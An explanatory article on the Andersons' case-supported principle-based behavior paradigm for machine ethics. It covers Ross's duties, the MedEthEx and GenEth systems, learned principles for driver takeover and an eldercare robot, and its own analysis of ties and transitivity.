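# The Andersons' case-supported principle-based behavior paradigm for ethical robots

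## What is case-supported principle-based behavior, and where did it come from?

Case-supported principle-based behavior (CPB) is a method for making robots and other autonomous machines act ethically. It starts with cases, which are described situations where an agent could take either of two actions and ethicists agree on which is better. A computer program generalizes those judgments into an explicit principle for determining which of two actions is ethically preferable. The robot then uses the principle to rank its available actions and performs the highest-ranked one. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson developed the method over more than a decade, and *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) sets it out in full.

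After the learning is over, the cases also help the robot explain its behavior. Each part of the principle traces back to the cases that produced it, so when somebody asks why the robot chose one action over another, it can cite the relevant part of the principle and, by analogy, the cases behind it. The ranking also matters because designers had until then mostly blocked unacceptable behavior in an ad hoc way, which, Anderson and Anderson complain, often restricted machines more than necessary. That approach also left out a large part of ethics, since a robot that only avoids forbidden actions has no reason to help anyone.

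### Machine ethics

CPB belongs to machine ethics, the study of how machines can behave ethically, rather than how people should use them. Anderson and Anderson explain the difference with two vacuum cleaners in *Machine Ethics*, an essay collection they edited (Cambridge University Press, 2011). A person steers an ordinary vacuum cleaner and is responsible for what it does, whereas a Roomba moves around by itself, and supervising its every move would remove the benefit of having it.

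A vacuum cleaner has few ethical decisions to make, but the same introduction describes a demonstration video in which a robot raises several ethical problems while doing little more than setting and giving reminders. The robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, asks to see the empty pillbox and lectures her on the importance of taking it. A relative watches over the internet, and nothing indicates that the woman knows. Later the robot reminds her that her favorite show is starting, but she has guests and tells it to go away. It answers, "You don't love me anymore." The Andersons object to the paternalism, the apparent breach of privacy and the pretense that the machine is capable of love.

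In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson recalled that the two conceived the idea of machine ethics at the turn of the century, when most people took it for science fiction. For that reason, they kept to immediate, practical problems. Their first paper on the subject, written with the computer scientist Chris Armen, dates from 2004. In the fall of 2005 they co-chaired a symposium on machine ethics for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI's summary of the meeting distinguishes the new subject from the usual concerns of computer ethics, such as hacking, software property and privacy. The proceedings (AAAI, 2005) cover topics ranging from a utilitarian mobile robot to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. A special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* followed in 2006 and an invited article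 in *AI Magazine* in 2007. According to the biographical note to *Machine Ethics with Susan and Michael Anderson*, this work and the symposium helped to establish the field.

The philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents, also in the 2011 volume, explains much of CPB's design. A cash machine is an implicit ethical agent because its programmers made sure that it does not cheat the bank or the customer, but it contains no representation of why cheating is wrong. An explicit ethical agent calculates the best action from ethical principles, much as a chess program calculates a move. Susan Anderson holds that the goal of the field is to create explicit ethical agents, because people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify its conduct by a principle they can understand and find plausible. Others in the volume, including Bruce McLaren, do not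 want machines to make ethical decisions at all.

### Ross's duties and the missing procedure

The Andersons first took the machine's principle from hedonistic act utilitarianism, the ethical theory that looks easiest to program. On this theory, the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone equally. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes a program called Jeremy, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. For each action, the user enters how much pleasure or displeasure each affected person would feel (from 2 to –2) and how likely that is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the products and recommends the action with the highest total.

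The Andersons had no trouble with the arithmetic of utilitarianism, but most ethicists reject the theory because it can justify violating one person's rights for a greater total good, e.g., killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which permits people to act only in ways they could will everyone to act, protects rights better, but critics say it ignores consequences. The Andersons concluded that any theory with a single absolute duty is too simple.

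The Andersons turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that people have several duties and that none of them is absolute. He called these prima facie duties, meaning that each one binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Ross listed seven: keeping promises (fidelity), making amends for wrongs, returning favors (gratitude), justice, doing good (beneficence), avoiding harm (nonmaleficence) and improving oneself. He allowed that the list could change.

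In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, a 2009 article for general readers, Anderson and Anderson describe an everyday conflict between duties. A woman has promised to clean out the overflowing gutters on her elderly parents' house today. Just as she is leaving, a friend whose car has broken down calls for a ride and points out that the woman owes her a favor. The woman now has real duties that she cannot all fulfil. Fidelity is a reason to help her parents, gratitude is a reason to help her friend, and beneficence is a reason to help either.

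Ross's approach is attractive because it considers consequences as well as rights and promises. It also adapts to its setting, since fields such as medicine and journalism may need different lists of duties. The Andersons reject both a single duty and a fixed ranking of duties, such as the one in Asimov's laws, because either would make one duty absolute. In the 2021 interview, Michael Anderson gives the example of a robot's duty to maintain itself, which should come first when nothing else is pressing but not when a person would come to great harm in the meantime.

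Ross's only answer for the woman with the gutters was that she should consult her intuition, which a machine doesn't have. The Andersons think this is a poor answer for humans too, because people may have no intuition about a case or may disagree, and they tend to give the most weight to whichever duty suits their own interests. Anderson and colleagues require a good theory to be consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They argue that without a procedure for settling conflicts, Ross's theory can fail on all four counts, because one duty makes an action right, another makes the same action wrong, and the agent still doesn't know what to do.

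CPB is meant to supply that procedure. The Andersons took the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, whose method of reflective equilibrium moves back and forth between general principles and judgments about cases, revising as it goes. They had a computer do the generalizing with inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that infers logical rules from positive and negative examples, and the result is a rule that a person can read and dispute. Here a positive example is a pair of actions with the better one first, and a negative example is the same pair reversed.

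### MedEthEx

The team first tried the approach in a medical adviser called MedEthEx. Instead of Ross's seven duties, it used the four in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: beneficence, nonmaleficence, justice and respect for the patient's autonomy. Medicine also suited the team because bioethicists have long argued over real cases and agree more than ethicists in other fields, and because one team member had a background in the subject.

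Anderson and colleagues confined the program to one dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health-care worker recommended, and the worker must decide whether to accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Justice is not relevant to this dilemma, which leaves three duties. A refusal counts as fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation well enough and is sufficiently free of outside pressure and of inner obstacles such as pain or irrational fear.

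Each action receives a score on each duty, from –2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Only 18 cases (2 × 3 × 3) are possible, because the refusal is either fully autonomous or not, and the harm and the loss of benefit that would follow from accepting it can each be absent, moderate or severe. The team gave the program the verdicts on four of these cases.

| | What the patient refuses, and why | Harm if the worker accepts | Benefit lost | Fully autonomous? | Verdict |
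|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An antibiotic for an infection likely to kill him; long-standing religious beliefs | Severe | Great | Yes | Accept |
| 2 | Medication to ease some symptoms of a virus; false rumors that it is unsafe | None | Some | No | Accept |
| 3 | Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life; he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Some | Some | No | Try again |
| 4 | Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face; resignation that his doctor puts down to depression | None | Great | No | Try again |

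The program learned from these cases that a health-care worker should try again if the patient's refusal is less than fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or lose a great benefit. Otherwise, she should accept the refusal. Over the 18 cases, the rule gives "try again" seven times and "accept" eleven times. In one case outside the training set, a milder version of the first, the patient refuses an antibiotic on religious grounds, but the complications he risks are unlikely to be severe. The rule again favors accepting his decision, and the Andersons say medical ethicists would too.

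Anderson and colleagues remark that fixed weights for the duties cannot express the relations between them, and the first and third training cases are enough to prove it. With fixed weights, an action's total is the weighted sum of its scores, where H is the weight for avoiding harm, B for benefit and A for autonomy. In the third case, trying again is right. It scores (+1, +1, –1) on the three duties and accepting scores (–1, –1, +1), so trying again gets the higher total only if H + B is greater than A. In the first case, accepting is right. It scores (–2, –2, +2) and trying again scores (+2, +2, –1), so accepting gets the higher total only if 3A is greater than 4(H + B). Together, the two conditions require 3A to be greater than 4A, which is impossible if A is positive. A logical rule can fit both cases because it can treat full autonomy as a threshold.

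The Andersons say that the rule gives the correct answer in all 14 remaining cases. They also believe that nobody had stated it before, although it was implicit in what ethicists already thought, and that it supports Ross's view that causing harm is worse than failing to help. But the "correct" answers came from a discussion by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, whose views the team took to reflect a general consensus. No independent panel judged the 14 cases. The training cases also showed the program almost exactly where the verdict changes. The second and third differ only in whether there is harm, and the second and fourth only in how much benefit is at stake, yet the two cases in each pair have opposite verdicts. MedEthEx does show that a handful of verdicts can yield a readable rule for conflicts among Ross-style duties, at least in a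 dilemma this small.

### From adviser to robot

The team deliberately limited MedEthEx to giving advice. They expected the public to accept an adviser more readily than a machine that acts on its own, and an adviser can also ask its user for the facts it needs and leave the hard cases to people. The next system, EthEl (short for Ethical Eldercare System), was designed to act on its own. It had to decide when to remind a patient to take medication and, if the patient refused, whether the refusal was serious enough to report to a supervisor. EthEl reused the rule from MedEthEx without new training, but notified the supervisor where MedEthEx would have advised trying again. By 2010 the Andersons had put a prototype into a Nao, a small humanoid robot. *Robot Be Good*, their article for *Scientific American*, presented it as the first robot programmed to act on an ethical principle.

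All of these systems relied on a list of duties and a scale that people had fixed beforehand. In 2009, Anderson and Anderson said they wanted to start with at most one duty instead and add others when cases called for them. If ethicists gave different verdicts on two cases with identical scores, either the description was missing a relevant feature or the scale was too coarse. Anderson and Anderson (2014) turned this plan into a program, *GenEth*, which works out the features, duties and principle for a given field through a dialogue with ethicists. The Andersons have used it for medication reminders and the earlier treatment dilemma, and outside medicine for search and rescue and for deciding when a car should take control from its driver.

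The GenEth paper already uses the term "principle-based behavior paradigm." The 2015 paper added "case-supported" to the name and described the full paradigm, of which GenEth is one part. Besides a principle, a robot needs a defined set of ethically significant actions and a way to determine, from moment to moment, how each action bears on each duty. Its makers need a way to test the principle against the judgment of ethicists. The paradigm depends on those ethicists agreeing, which Anderson and Anderson expect because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another.

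Two papers with Vincent Berenz then applied the method to a robot that cares for the elderly. The Andersons and Berenz presented *A Value Driven Agent* (2017) at an AAAI workshop in San Francisco. Their longer account, *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018), covers both a simulated robot and a real one. The *Proceedings of the IEEE* published it online in October 2018 and in its 2019 volume. These papers call a machine that runs on CPB a "value-driven agent". *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) uses the same term and adds a method, from the formal theory of argumentation, by which such an agent can justify and explain its choices.

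## How does the program learn a principle from cases?

An ethicist starts a GenEth session by typing in a dilemma and its two possible actions, then enters cases one at a time. For each case, the ethicist names the ethically relevant features, estimates how strongly each is present and records which action is better. After every case, the program searches for a principle that fits all the verdicts so far. It displays the principle in English, along with a graph that links each case to its features, its duties and the clause of the principle it satisfies. Anderson and Anderson wrote the software in Common Lisp and released it as a free download for Macs.

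### Features, duties, actions and cases

The representation in Anderson and Anderson's GenEth paper uses only integers and lists of integers. A *feature* is something about an action that affects whether it is right, such as harm or respect for autonomy. Its score is positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent.

Each feature has one *duty*, to maximize it or to minimize it, and GenEth infers which from the verdict. If a feature is present in the better action or absent from the worse one, the duty is to maximize it; in the opposite case, the duty is to minimize it. GenEth scores duties as MedEthEx did, with negative numbers for violations, so an action that scores 2 for harm scores –2 on the duty to minimize harm.

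An *action* is just a list of duty scores. The Andersons accept that time and probability also matter in ethical decisions, but they regard these as influences on the scores, which another part of the robot has to work out.

GenEth stores a *case* as a list of duty differentials. Subtracting the worse action's score on each duty from the better action's gives a positive case, and reversing every sign gives a negative case.

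A *principle* is a set of clauses, each with a lower bound for every duty differential. Action a₁ is preferable to action a₂ if, in at least one clause, every differential meets or exceeds its bound. With n duties and m clauses, the formula is:

p(a₁, a₂) ← (Δd₁ ≥ v₁₁ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙ₁) ∨ … ∨ (Δd₁ ≥ v₁ₘ ∧ … ∧ Δdₙ ≥ vₙₘ)

Here Δdᵢ is a₁'s score on duty i minus a₂'s score, vᵢⱼ is the bound for duty i in clause j, ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". If a bound is negative, a₁ can score somewhat lower than a₂ on that duty and still be preferred. The lowest possible bound has no effect, so the Andersons leave it out when they write a principle.

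Hooker and Kim object to this way of scoring autonomy in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018). They imagine a company that testifies falsely against a manager and sends her to prison, which satisfies the media and raises the share price. If 10,000 people each gain one unit of benefit, they argue, the violation of her autonomy must score –10,001 to outweigh the total. If there were only one shareholder, –2 would be enough. They see no reason why her autonomy should count for more when more people would gain from violating it.

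This arithmetic adds up scores on different duties, which GenEth doesn't do. If every clause sets a lower bound on autonomy, no amount of benefit can make up for a violation that falls below that bound. The objection is stronger against the autonomy score itself, because the program contains no definition of autonomy and depends on the ethicist to score it sensibly.

### Raising the bounds

A principle "covers" a case if it holds for the case's differentials. GenEth begins with a one-clause principle whose bounds are all at their lowest possible values. This principle makes every action preferable to every other, so it covers every positive and negative case. The program then raises the bounds step by step until the clause covers no negative case. If the clause no longer covers a positive case, the program adds another clause with its bounds at their lowest values. It raises those bounds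 until the new clause covers no negative case but still covers at least one positive case that earlier clauses miss. The process ends when the principle covers every positive case and no negative case.

The main example in the GenEth paper is a car that can take control from its driver, who may be speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. The car has five duties, all to be maximized: preventing collisions, staying in the lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping within the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The differentials below are in that order.

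| Situation | Better action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. The driver weaves in and out of the lane on an open road | Take control | (0, 2, –2, 0, 0) |
| 3. The driver is speeding to take a passenger to a hospital | Leave the driver in control | (0, 0, 2, –2, 2) |
| 4. The driver starts to brake for a bale of hay and cannot change lanes; a vehicle close behind would hit the car if it braked suddenly | Take control | (1, 0, –2, 0, 4) |
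| 5. The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | (0, 0, –2, 4, 0) |
| 6. The driver is about to hit a person, cannot change lanes and has not begun to brake | Take control | (0, 0, –2, 0, 2) |

When the ethicist enters case 1, GenEth has only the duties about collisions, lane and autonomy, so the case is (0, 0, 2) and its reverse is (0, 0, –2). Scores run from –1 to 1 and differentials from –2 to 2, so the starting clause is (–2, –2, –2). Raising the autonomy bound to –1 is enough to exclude the reverse while still admitting the case. The rule is now "autonomy at least –1".

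That rule is broad for one drawn from a single verdict, since it even favors an action that respects autonomy slightly less than the alternative. GenEth generalizes as far as the negative cases allow and relies on later cases to correct the result. Anderson and colleagues noticed the same tendency in MedEthEx and described the region its clauses covered as "somewhat speculative".

Case 2, the weaving driver, is (0, 2, –2), and its reverse is (0, –2, 2). The old rule wrongly misses the case and covers its reverse, so GenEth starts again from the lowest bounds. To exclude both negative cases, the clause now needs "lane at least –1" as well as "autonomy at least –1", but it still misses case 2. The program therefore adds a second clause, "lane at least 1". The bound must be above 0 to exclude the reverse of case 1, which has a lane differential of 0.

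Case 3 introduces the duties about speed and harm but leaves the principle unchanged, because the autonomy clause already covers the drive to the hospital. Case 4 needs a wider scale, from –2 to 2, for both collisions and harm. Its reverse, (–1, 0, 2, 0, –4), satisfies the autonomy clause, so GenEth adds "harm prevention at least –3" to that clause to exclude it. GenEth also creates a new clause, "collision prevention at least 1", to cover Case 4.

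From all six cases, GenEth learned a principle with five clauses. One action is preferable to the other if its differentials satisfy any of these:

- lane ≥ 1
- collision prevention ≥ 1
- harm prevention ≥ 1
- speed limit ≥ 1 and harm prevention ≥ –1
- lane ≥ –1, autonomy ≥ –1, speed limit ≥ –1 and harm prevention ≥ –1

In plain terms, an action is preferable if it is better at keeping the car in its lane, avoiding a collision or protecting people. Slowing a speeding car is also preferable unless doing so puts someone at risk, an exception that comes from the hospital case. The last clause protects the driver's autonomy as long as doing so doesn't compromise the other duties much. It covers case 1, and the speed-limit clause covers case 5. The paper's text swaps the numbers of these two clauses.

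### What six cases leave open

Other principles fit the same six verdicts. For instance, the collision clause could be dropped, because case 4 also satisfies the harm-prevention clause. Anderson and colleagues had acknowledged that MedEthEx's cases allowed other sets of clauses, and that the set it learned reflected a bias toward constraining as few duties as possible.

The speed-limit bound of –1 in the last clause is stricter than the six verdicts require, since –3 would also exclude every negative case, so the verdicts don't show which bound is right. The choice matters when a driver is slightly over the limit and endangers nobody. If the speed scores are the same as in the hospital case, the differentials for taking control are (0, 0, –2, 2, 0). These satisfy the speed-limit clause, while the reversed differentials satisfy no clause, so the car takes over. With a bound of –3, the reversed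 differentials would satisfy the last clause, and the principle would hold in both directions. Neither action would then be preferable under the definition in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*.

Such ties can be alarming. For example, the car may be able to avoid a pedestrian only by taking control and swerving out of its lane. Taking control satisfies one clause because it does better on harm prevention, and leaving the driver in control satisfies another because it does better on staying in the lane. Under the principle, leaving the lane and hitting the pedestrian are therefore tied. None of the six cases involves a conflict between those two duties.

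The scales allow 18,225 combinations of the five differentials. By a count that is not in the Andersons' papers, 12,995 of these (71%) are ties, although many of the combinations would never occur on a road. The Andersons say that so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system should do and that more cases would probably refine the principle. For example, if an ethicist entered the swerving car as a case, with harm scored as in case 6, the reverse of that case would satisfy the lane clause, and GenEth would have to add a harm-prevention bound to that clause.

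### When two cases contradict each other

If two cases have identical differentials but opposite verdicts, no principle can fit both. GenEth detects such contradictions automatically. The ethicist then resolves them by adding a missing feature or widening the range of scores, as the Andersons planned in 2009.

The published example uses both remedies, and the two speeding drivers show how each one works. Suppose GenEth had only the duties about autonomy and the speed limit, with scores from –1 to 1. Leaving the driver in control would then have the differentials (2, –2) both on the way to the hospital, where it is right, and in case 5, where it is wrong. Adding harm prevention would separate the cases, because only the hospital driver has a passenger who may be in danger. Extending the speed scale to 2 would also separate them, because the driver in case 5 is going much faster.

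Anderson and Anderson think this is also useful when ethicists disagree. The program can show whether they have different features in mind, see different degrees of the same features, or give the features different weight, and they can then discuss that point. A weakness of the remedy is that an ethicist can remove any contradiction by adding a feature, and GenEth cannot distinguish a morally important difference from one invented to justify a bad verdict.

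### Why inductive logic programming?

The Andersons needed a method that could learn from very few examples, because ethicists agree on few cases. They also wanted a rule that people could read and that could express more than a weighted sum of duties.

The Andersons had a good reason to reject weights, because no set of weights fits the verdicts in all four of MedEthEx's training cases. The first and third cases rule out any positive weight for autonomy. The other two have the differentials (0, –2, 2) and (0, 4, –2), in the order harm, benefit and autonomy. Doubling the former and adding the latter gives (0, 0, 2), so these two cases require a positive weight for autonomy.

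For the driving cases, however, a weighted sum would do at least as well as the clauses. Weights of 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2 reproduce all six verdicts. The weaving driver's case, for example, scores 2 × 2 – 2 = 2 in favor of taking control. These weights would make the car stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian, but raising the last weight to 4 corrects that without changing the other verdicts.

Support vector machines, which learn a boundary between two classes of examples, can handle non-linear relations, but the Andersons rejected them because their models have almost no explanatory power. Other programs can extract rules from such a model, but the rules may overlap or leave gaps, or the extraction may use up training cases, which are scarce in ethics. Decision trees, which classify examples through a series of questions, looked more rigorous than ILP. But when the Andersons tried one on the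 driving cases, its rule was harder to read and covered fewer cases outside the training set. Greater coverage also has a drawback, since a principle that covers both a case and its reverse produces a tie.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, likewise recommend ILP for machine ethics because it needs few examples and produces rules that people can inspect and adjust. They add that it can learn complex relations and use background knowledge. GenEth makes little use of either ability, since its clauses only set thresholds for a list of numbers, and the Andersons argue that ethical principles don't need anything richer. Dyoub and colleagues also describe MedEthEx as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum of duty scores, but its designers rejected that method.

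### Is the ranking transitive?

A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between a and b and between b and c, it also holds between a and c. In 2006, Anderson and colleagues said they did not know, among other things, whether relations between duties are transitive, and gave this uncertainty as a reason for using ILP. The GenEth paper, however, describes a principle as defining a transitive relation that divides actions into ranked groups, where actions in the same group are equally preferable. Anderson and Anderson repeat this description in their 2015 paper on CPB.

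The published driving principle does not have this property. The following counterexample is a fresh calculation, not one from the Andersons' papers. It uses three actions, with scores in the same order as before:

- a = (0, 0, –1, 0, 0), which overrides the driver and achieves nothing
- b = (0, –1, 0, 0, 1), which leaves the lane and prevents some harm
- c = (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), which respects the driver's autonomy

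| Comparison | Differentials | A clause it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | (0, 1, –1, 0, –1) | Lane |
| b over c | (0, –1, –1, 0, 1) | Harm prevention |
| a over c | (0, 0, –2, 0, 0) | None |
| b over a | (0, –1, 1, 0, 1) | Harm prevention |
| c over b | (0, 1, 1, 0, –1) | Lane |
| c over a | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) | Autonomy (the last clause) |

The principle ranks action a over b and also b over a, so the two tie. Actions b and c tie for the same reason. But c beats a, because the principle does not also rank a over c. The three actions therefore cannot be sorted into ranked groups, because the ties would put them all in one group, where a and c should be equal.

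Negative bounds can cause the same problem even without the lane or harm clauses. The last clause allows a loss of 1 on autonomy, but two such losses in a row add up to 2, which it does not allow.

The principle never produces a circle in which each action clearly beats the next. An action clearly beats another only if it does at least as well at avoiding collisions, staying in lane and preventing harm, so all the actions in a circle would have to be equal on those three duties. When actions are equal on these, the winner must also do at least as well on the speed limit, so they would have to be equal there too. Each action would then have to respect autonomy more than the next, all the way around the circle, which is impossible.

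The ties can still make a sorting program rank actions wrongly, and *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* describes the principle as the comparison function for such a program. A program that compares only neighboring actions would accept the order a, b, c and leave a at the top, although c beats it. Comparing every pair and discarding any action that another clearly beats would avoid this mistake. Transitivity can fail only when a robot uses such a principle to rank three or more actions. GenEth learned the driving principle for a choice between two, taking control or leaving the driver in control, so the problem does not arise there.

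## How does an eldercare robot use the principle to choose an action?

The Nao robot of 2010 had a single task, which was to get a patient to take a medication on time. Before it starts, an overseer, typically a physician, enters five facts:

- when the patient should take the medication
- the most harm that missing it could do (none, some or considerable)
- how many hours that harm would take to develop
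- the most good the patient can expect from it
- how many hours the patient has before losing that benefit

The robot uses these facts to work out how quickly the possible harm or benefit grows. Anderson and Anderson explain that this rate depends on the maximum harm or benefit and the number of hours taken to reach it, and that the robot adjusts each action's duty scores as time passes. If the rate is constant, a harm that peaks after two hours grows four times as fast as an equal harm that peaks after eight.

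The robot balances the same three duties as MedEthEx. It can violate the patient's autonomy by reminding too often or reporting too soon. It reminds the patient once the scores make reminding preferable to not reminding. It can then walk over to the patient, bring the medication and talk to the patient about it. It emails the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose a considerable benefit, so it never sends an email when the patient skips a drug that only adds a little comfort.

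As Anderson and Anderson word it, the rule is the MedEthEx rule without the exception for a fully autonomous refusal, even though they assume that the patient is a competent adult. The robot would still report a patient who has thought the matter over and declines a useful drug.

A robot with several jobs also has to decide which one to do first. In their 2015 paper, Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with an imagined day in which EthEl works in an assisted-living facility. It leaves its charger and goes around offering help. It reminds a resident to take a medication that would make him more comfortable, but he is in the middle of a conversation and puts it off. EthEl accepts this because little is at stake. Later, when he will soon be in pain without the drug, he ignores a second reminder, and EthEl fetches a nurse. EthEl uses the same principle all day, but its choice changes because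 the actions' scores change, and with them which action ranks highest.

### From perceptions to an action

The eldercare robot that Anderson and colleagues later built has six possible actions:

- **Charge:** recharge the battery until it is sufficiently full.
- **Remind:** tell the patient that a medication is due, and bring it.
- **Engage:** approach a patient who has not moved for some time.
- **Warn:** tell a patient who refuses medication or doesn't respond that the robot will notify an overseer.
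- **Notify:** contact the overseer if the warning has no effect.
- **Seek task:** go to a waiting position when there is nothing else to do.

The robot chooses an action in four steps, which it repeats about ten times a second. It first reduces its sensor data and the overseer's input to ten yes-or-no perceptions. Two concern the battery (low, fully charged) and three concern medication (reminder time, reminded, refused). The other five are persistent immobility, engaged, no interaction, warned, and ignored warning.

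A decision tree then uses the perceptions to score each of the six actions on seven duties: honoring commitments, staying ready for work, minimizing harm to the patient, doing the patient good, minimizing non-interaction, respecting autonomy and preventing persistent immobility. The resulting table of 42 numbers is the action matrix. A sorting program uses the principle to rank the actions, and the robot carries out the highest-ranked one. Other software handles the walking and talking.

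*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* reproduces the robot's principle, which has ten clauses. An action is preferred to its rival if it meets any one of them. The numbers in brackets are differences between the two actions' duty scores. On any duty that a row leaves out, the action must score at least as high as its rival.

| Clause | Must do better on (by at least) | May do worse on (by at most) | May do worse on without limit |
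|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immobility (2) | Commitments (1), good (2) | Readiness, harm, non-interaction, autonomy |
| 2 | Immobility (1) | Commitments (1), good (2) | Readiness, harm |
| 3 | Autonomy (1) | Readiness (3), good (1) | – |
| 4 | Good (1) | Readiness (3) | – |
| 5 | – | Readiness (1) | – |
| 6 | Non-interaction (1) | Readiness (3), good (1), autonomy (1) | – |
| 7 | Harm (1) | Commitments (1), good (2) | Readiness, non-interaction, autonomy |
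| 8 | Commitments (1) | Readiness (3), good (2) | Non-interaction, autonomy |
| 9 | Readiness (3) | Good (2) | – |
| 10 | Harm (1) | Commitments (1), good (1), immobility (1) | Readiness, non-interaction, autonomy |

### When a reminder is due

*Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, a 2017 slide presentation by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, contains a complete action matrix. Reminding is the only action that honors a commitment, so a medication is presumably due. All six actions score 0 on harm, non-interaction and immobility, which leaves four duties to compare. The last column gives the scores for "remind" minus those for each other action, in the same order.

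| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Good | Autonomy | "Remind" minus this action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind | 1 | –1 | –1 | 0 | – |
| Charge | –1 | 1 | –1 | 0 | (2, –2, 0, 0) |
| Engage | –1 | –1 | –1 | 0 | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| Warn | –1 | 0 | –1 | –1 | (2, –1, 0, 1) |
| Notify | –1 | 0 | –1 | –2 | (2, –1, 0, 2) |
| Seek task | –1 | –1 | 1 | 0 | (2, 0, –2, 0) |

"Remind" is preferable to "engage" because it is better on commitments and equal on everything else. It leads both "charge" and "seek task" by 2 on commitments, but trails "charge" by 2 on readiness and "seek task" by 2 on the patient's good. Clause 8 is still satisfied in both cases, because it requires a lead of only 1 on commitments and allows deficits of up to 3 on readiness and 2 on good. The same clause covers the other three comparisons.

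None of the other actions can tie with "remind" either. Each is 2 behind on commitments, and no clause allows a deficit of more than 1. Because "remind" beats every other action outright, the choice here doesn't depend on whether the principle is transitive.

If the battery is also low, the principle does not settle whether the robot should deliver a medication or recharge first. The Andersons' papers do not include this calculation, but it follows from the published clauses. In a low-battery matrix from 2018, "charge" scores 2 on readiness and "remind" scores –2. With those two scores in the 2017 matrix, "remind" would be 4 behind on readiness, which is more than clause 8 allows, and it would not be preferable to "charge" under any other clause. "Charge" would still be 2 behind on commitments, so it would not be preferable to "remind" under any clause.

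In the 2015 paper, the robot may choose any of the actions that tie for first place. Michael Anderson said something similar in the 2021 interview published by Anderson and colleagues: if competing duties are that closely tied, the robot can pick either when time runs out. But a robot that decides ten times a second has to break the tie the same way each time, or it may keep switching between heading to the patient and heading to the charger.

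Clauses 4 and 9 determine whether the robot recharges or looks for something useful to do. Clause 4 favors "seek task" if it is 2 ahead on good and no more than 3 behind on readiness. Clause 9 favors "charge" if it is at least 3 ahead on readiness. The robot's duty to maintain itself can therefore be outweighed in the morning but not in the afternoon, even though the principle is the same. If the readiness gap is exactly 3, both clauses apply and the actions tie.

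### When the patient refuses

The 2018 paper works through a later moment, when the robot is fully charged and has reminded the patient, who has refused the medication. "Warn" and "notify" now score 1 on minimizing harm, while the other four actions score –1. "Warn" beats those four under clause 7. It also beats "notify", because it scores the same on minimizing harm and violates the patient's autonomy less (–1 instead of –2).

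With these scores, the robot would keep preferring a warning indefinitely. It can notify the overseer only if the decision tree changes the scores after the patient ignores the warning. So the escalation from reminder to warning to report, which looks like the robot's most ethically sensitive behavior, depends on the tree as much as on the principle.

Under clause 7, a lead of 1 on preventing harm is also enough to justify any loss of autonomy, provided that the action meets the clause's conditions on commitments, good and immobility. In this respect, the later principle is more like the 2010 rule than MedEthEx.

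Clause 1 is stranger because an action that is 2 ahead on preventing immobility can be preferable however much worse it is on harm. Suppose a patient has refused an important drug and has also been lying still for hours. If "engage" were 2 ahead of "notify" on immobility and met the clause's conditions on commitments and good, the robot would try to get the patient moving rather than call for help, even if "notify" were far better at preventing harm. No clause could reverse this ranking, since none allows a deficit of 2 on immobility. The principle fits all its training cases, so none of them can have had the opposite verdict. An ethicist who noticed the problem could correct it by adding a case with that verdict.

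### What the principle does not decide

The principle compares only the actions in the matrix. If the designers leave out calling an ambulance, for example, the robot will never call one, even when the situation clearly requires it. The principle also takes only the scores as input, not the situation itself.

CPB requires ethicists to agree on the cases behind a principle, but the decision tree that produces those scores comes from examples supplied by one person, the project's ethicist. The tree's inputs are also coarse. "Refused medication" is either true or false, regardless of whether the patient dislikes the taste, fears a side effect or misheard the question. None of the ten perceptions concerns what a particular patient values.

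A single wrong score can change the outcome. If a faulty clock or a bad training example leads the tree to give "remind" –1 instead of 1 on commitments in the 2017 matrix, "seek task" beats all five other actions under clause 4. The robot then goes to its waiting position while the patient misses a dose. If asked why, it can answer that this action did the patient the most good at an acceptable loss of readiness. That answer is correct given the scores, so someone who checked only the principle would not find the error.

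The explanation method in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* makes such an error easier to trace because it shows the scores along with the clause. It treats the choice as an argument in which each action is acceptable unless another action defeats it under some clause. After the refusal, "warn" defeats "charge" because preventing some harm, even with some loss of autonomy, is preferable to improving readiness. A nurse who reads this can at least ask whether the harm score is right. The explanation does not link the clause back to the cases that produced it. The paper leaves that link for future work, although it was one of the original attractions of CPB.

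The paper also begins to deal with faulty perceptions, which the earlier version of the robot took as facts. In its example, the robot perceives that its battery is low, fully charged and abnormal. Under an added rule, the robot accepts "fully charged" only when the battery is normal, so it concludes that the charge is low. It still chooses "warn". The remedy works because the two charge readings contradict each other, but it would not catch a single plausible mistake, such as hearing "yes" when the patient said "no".

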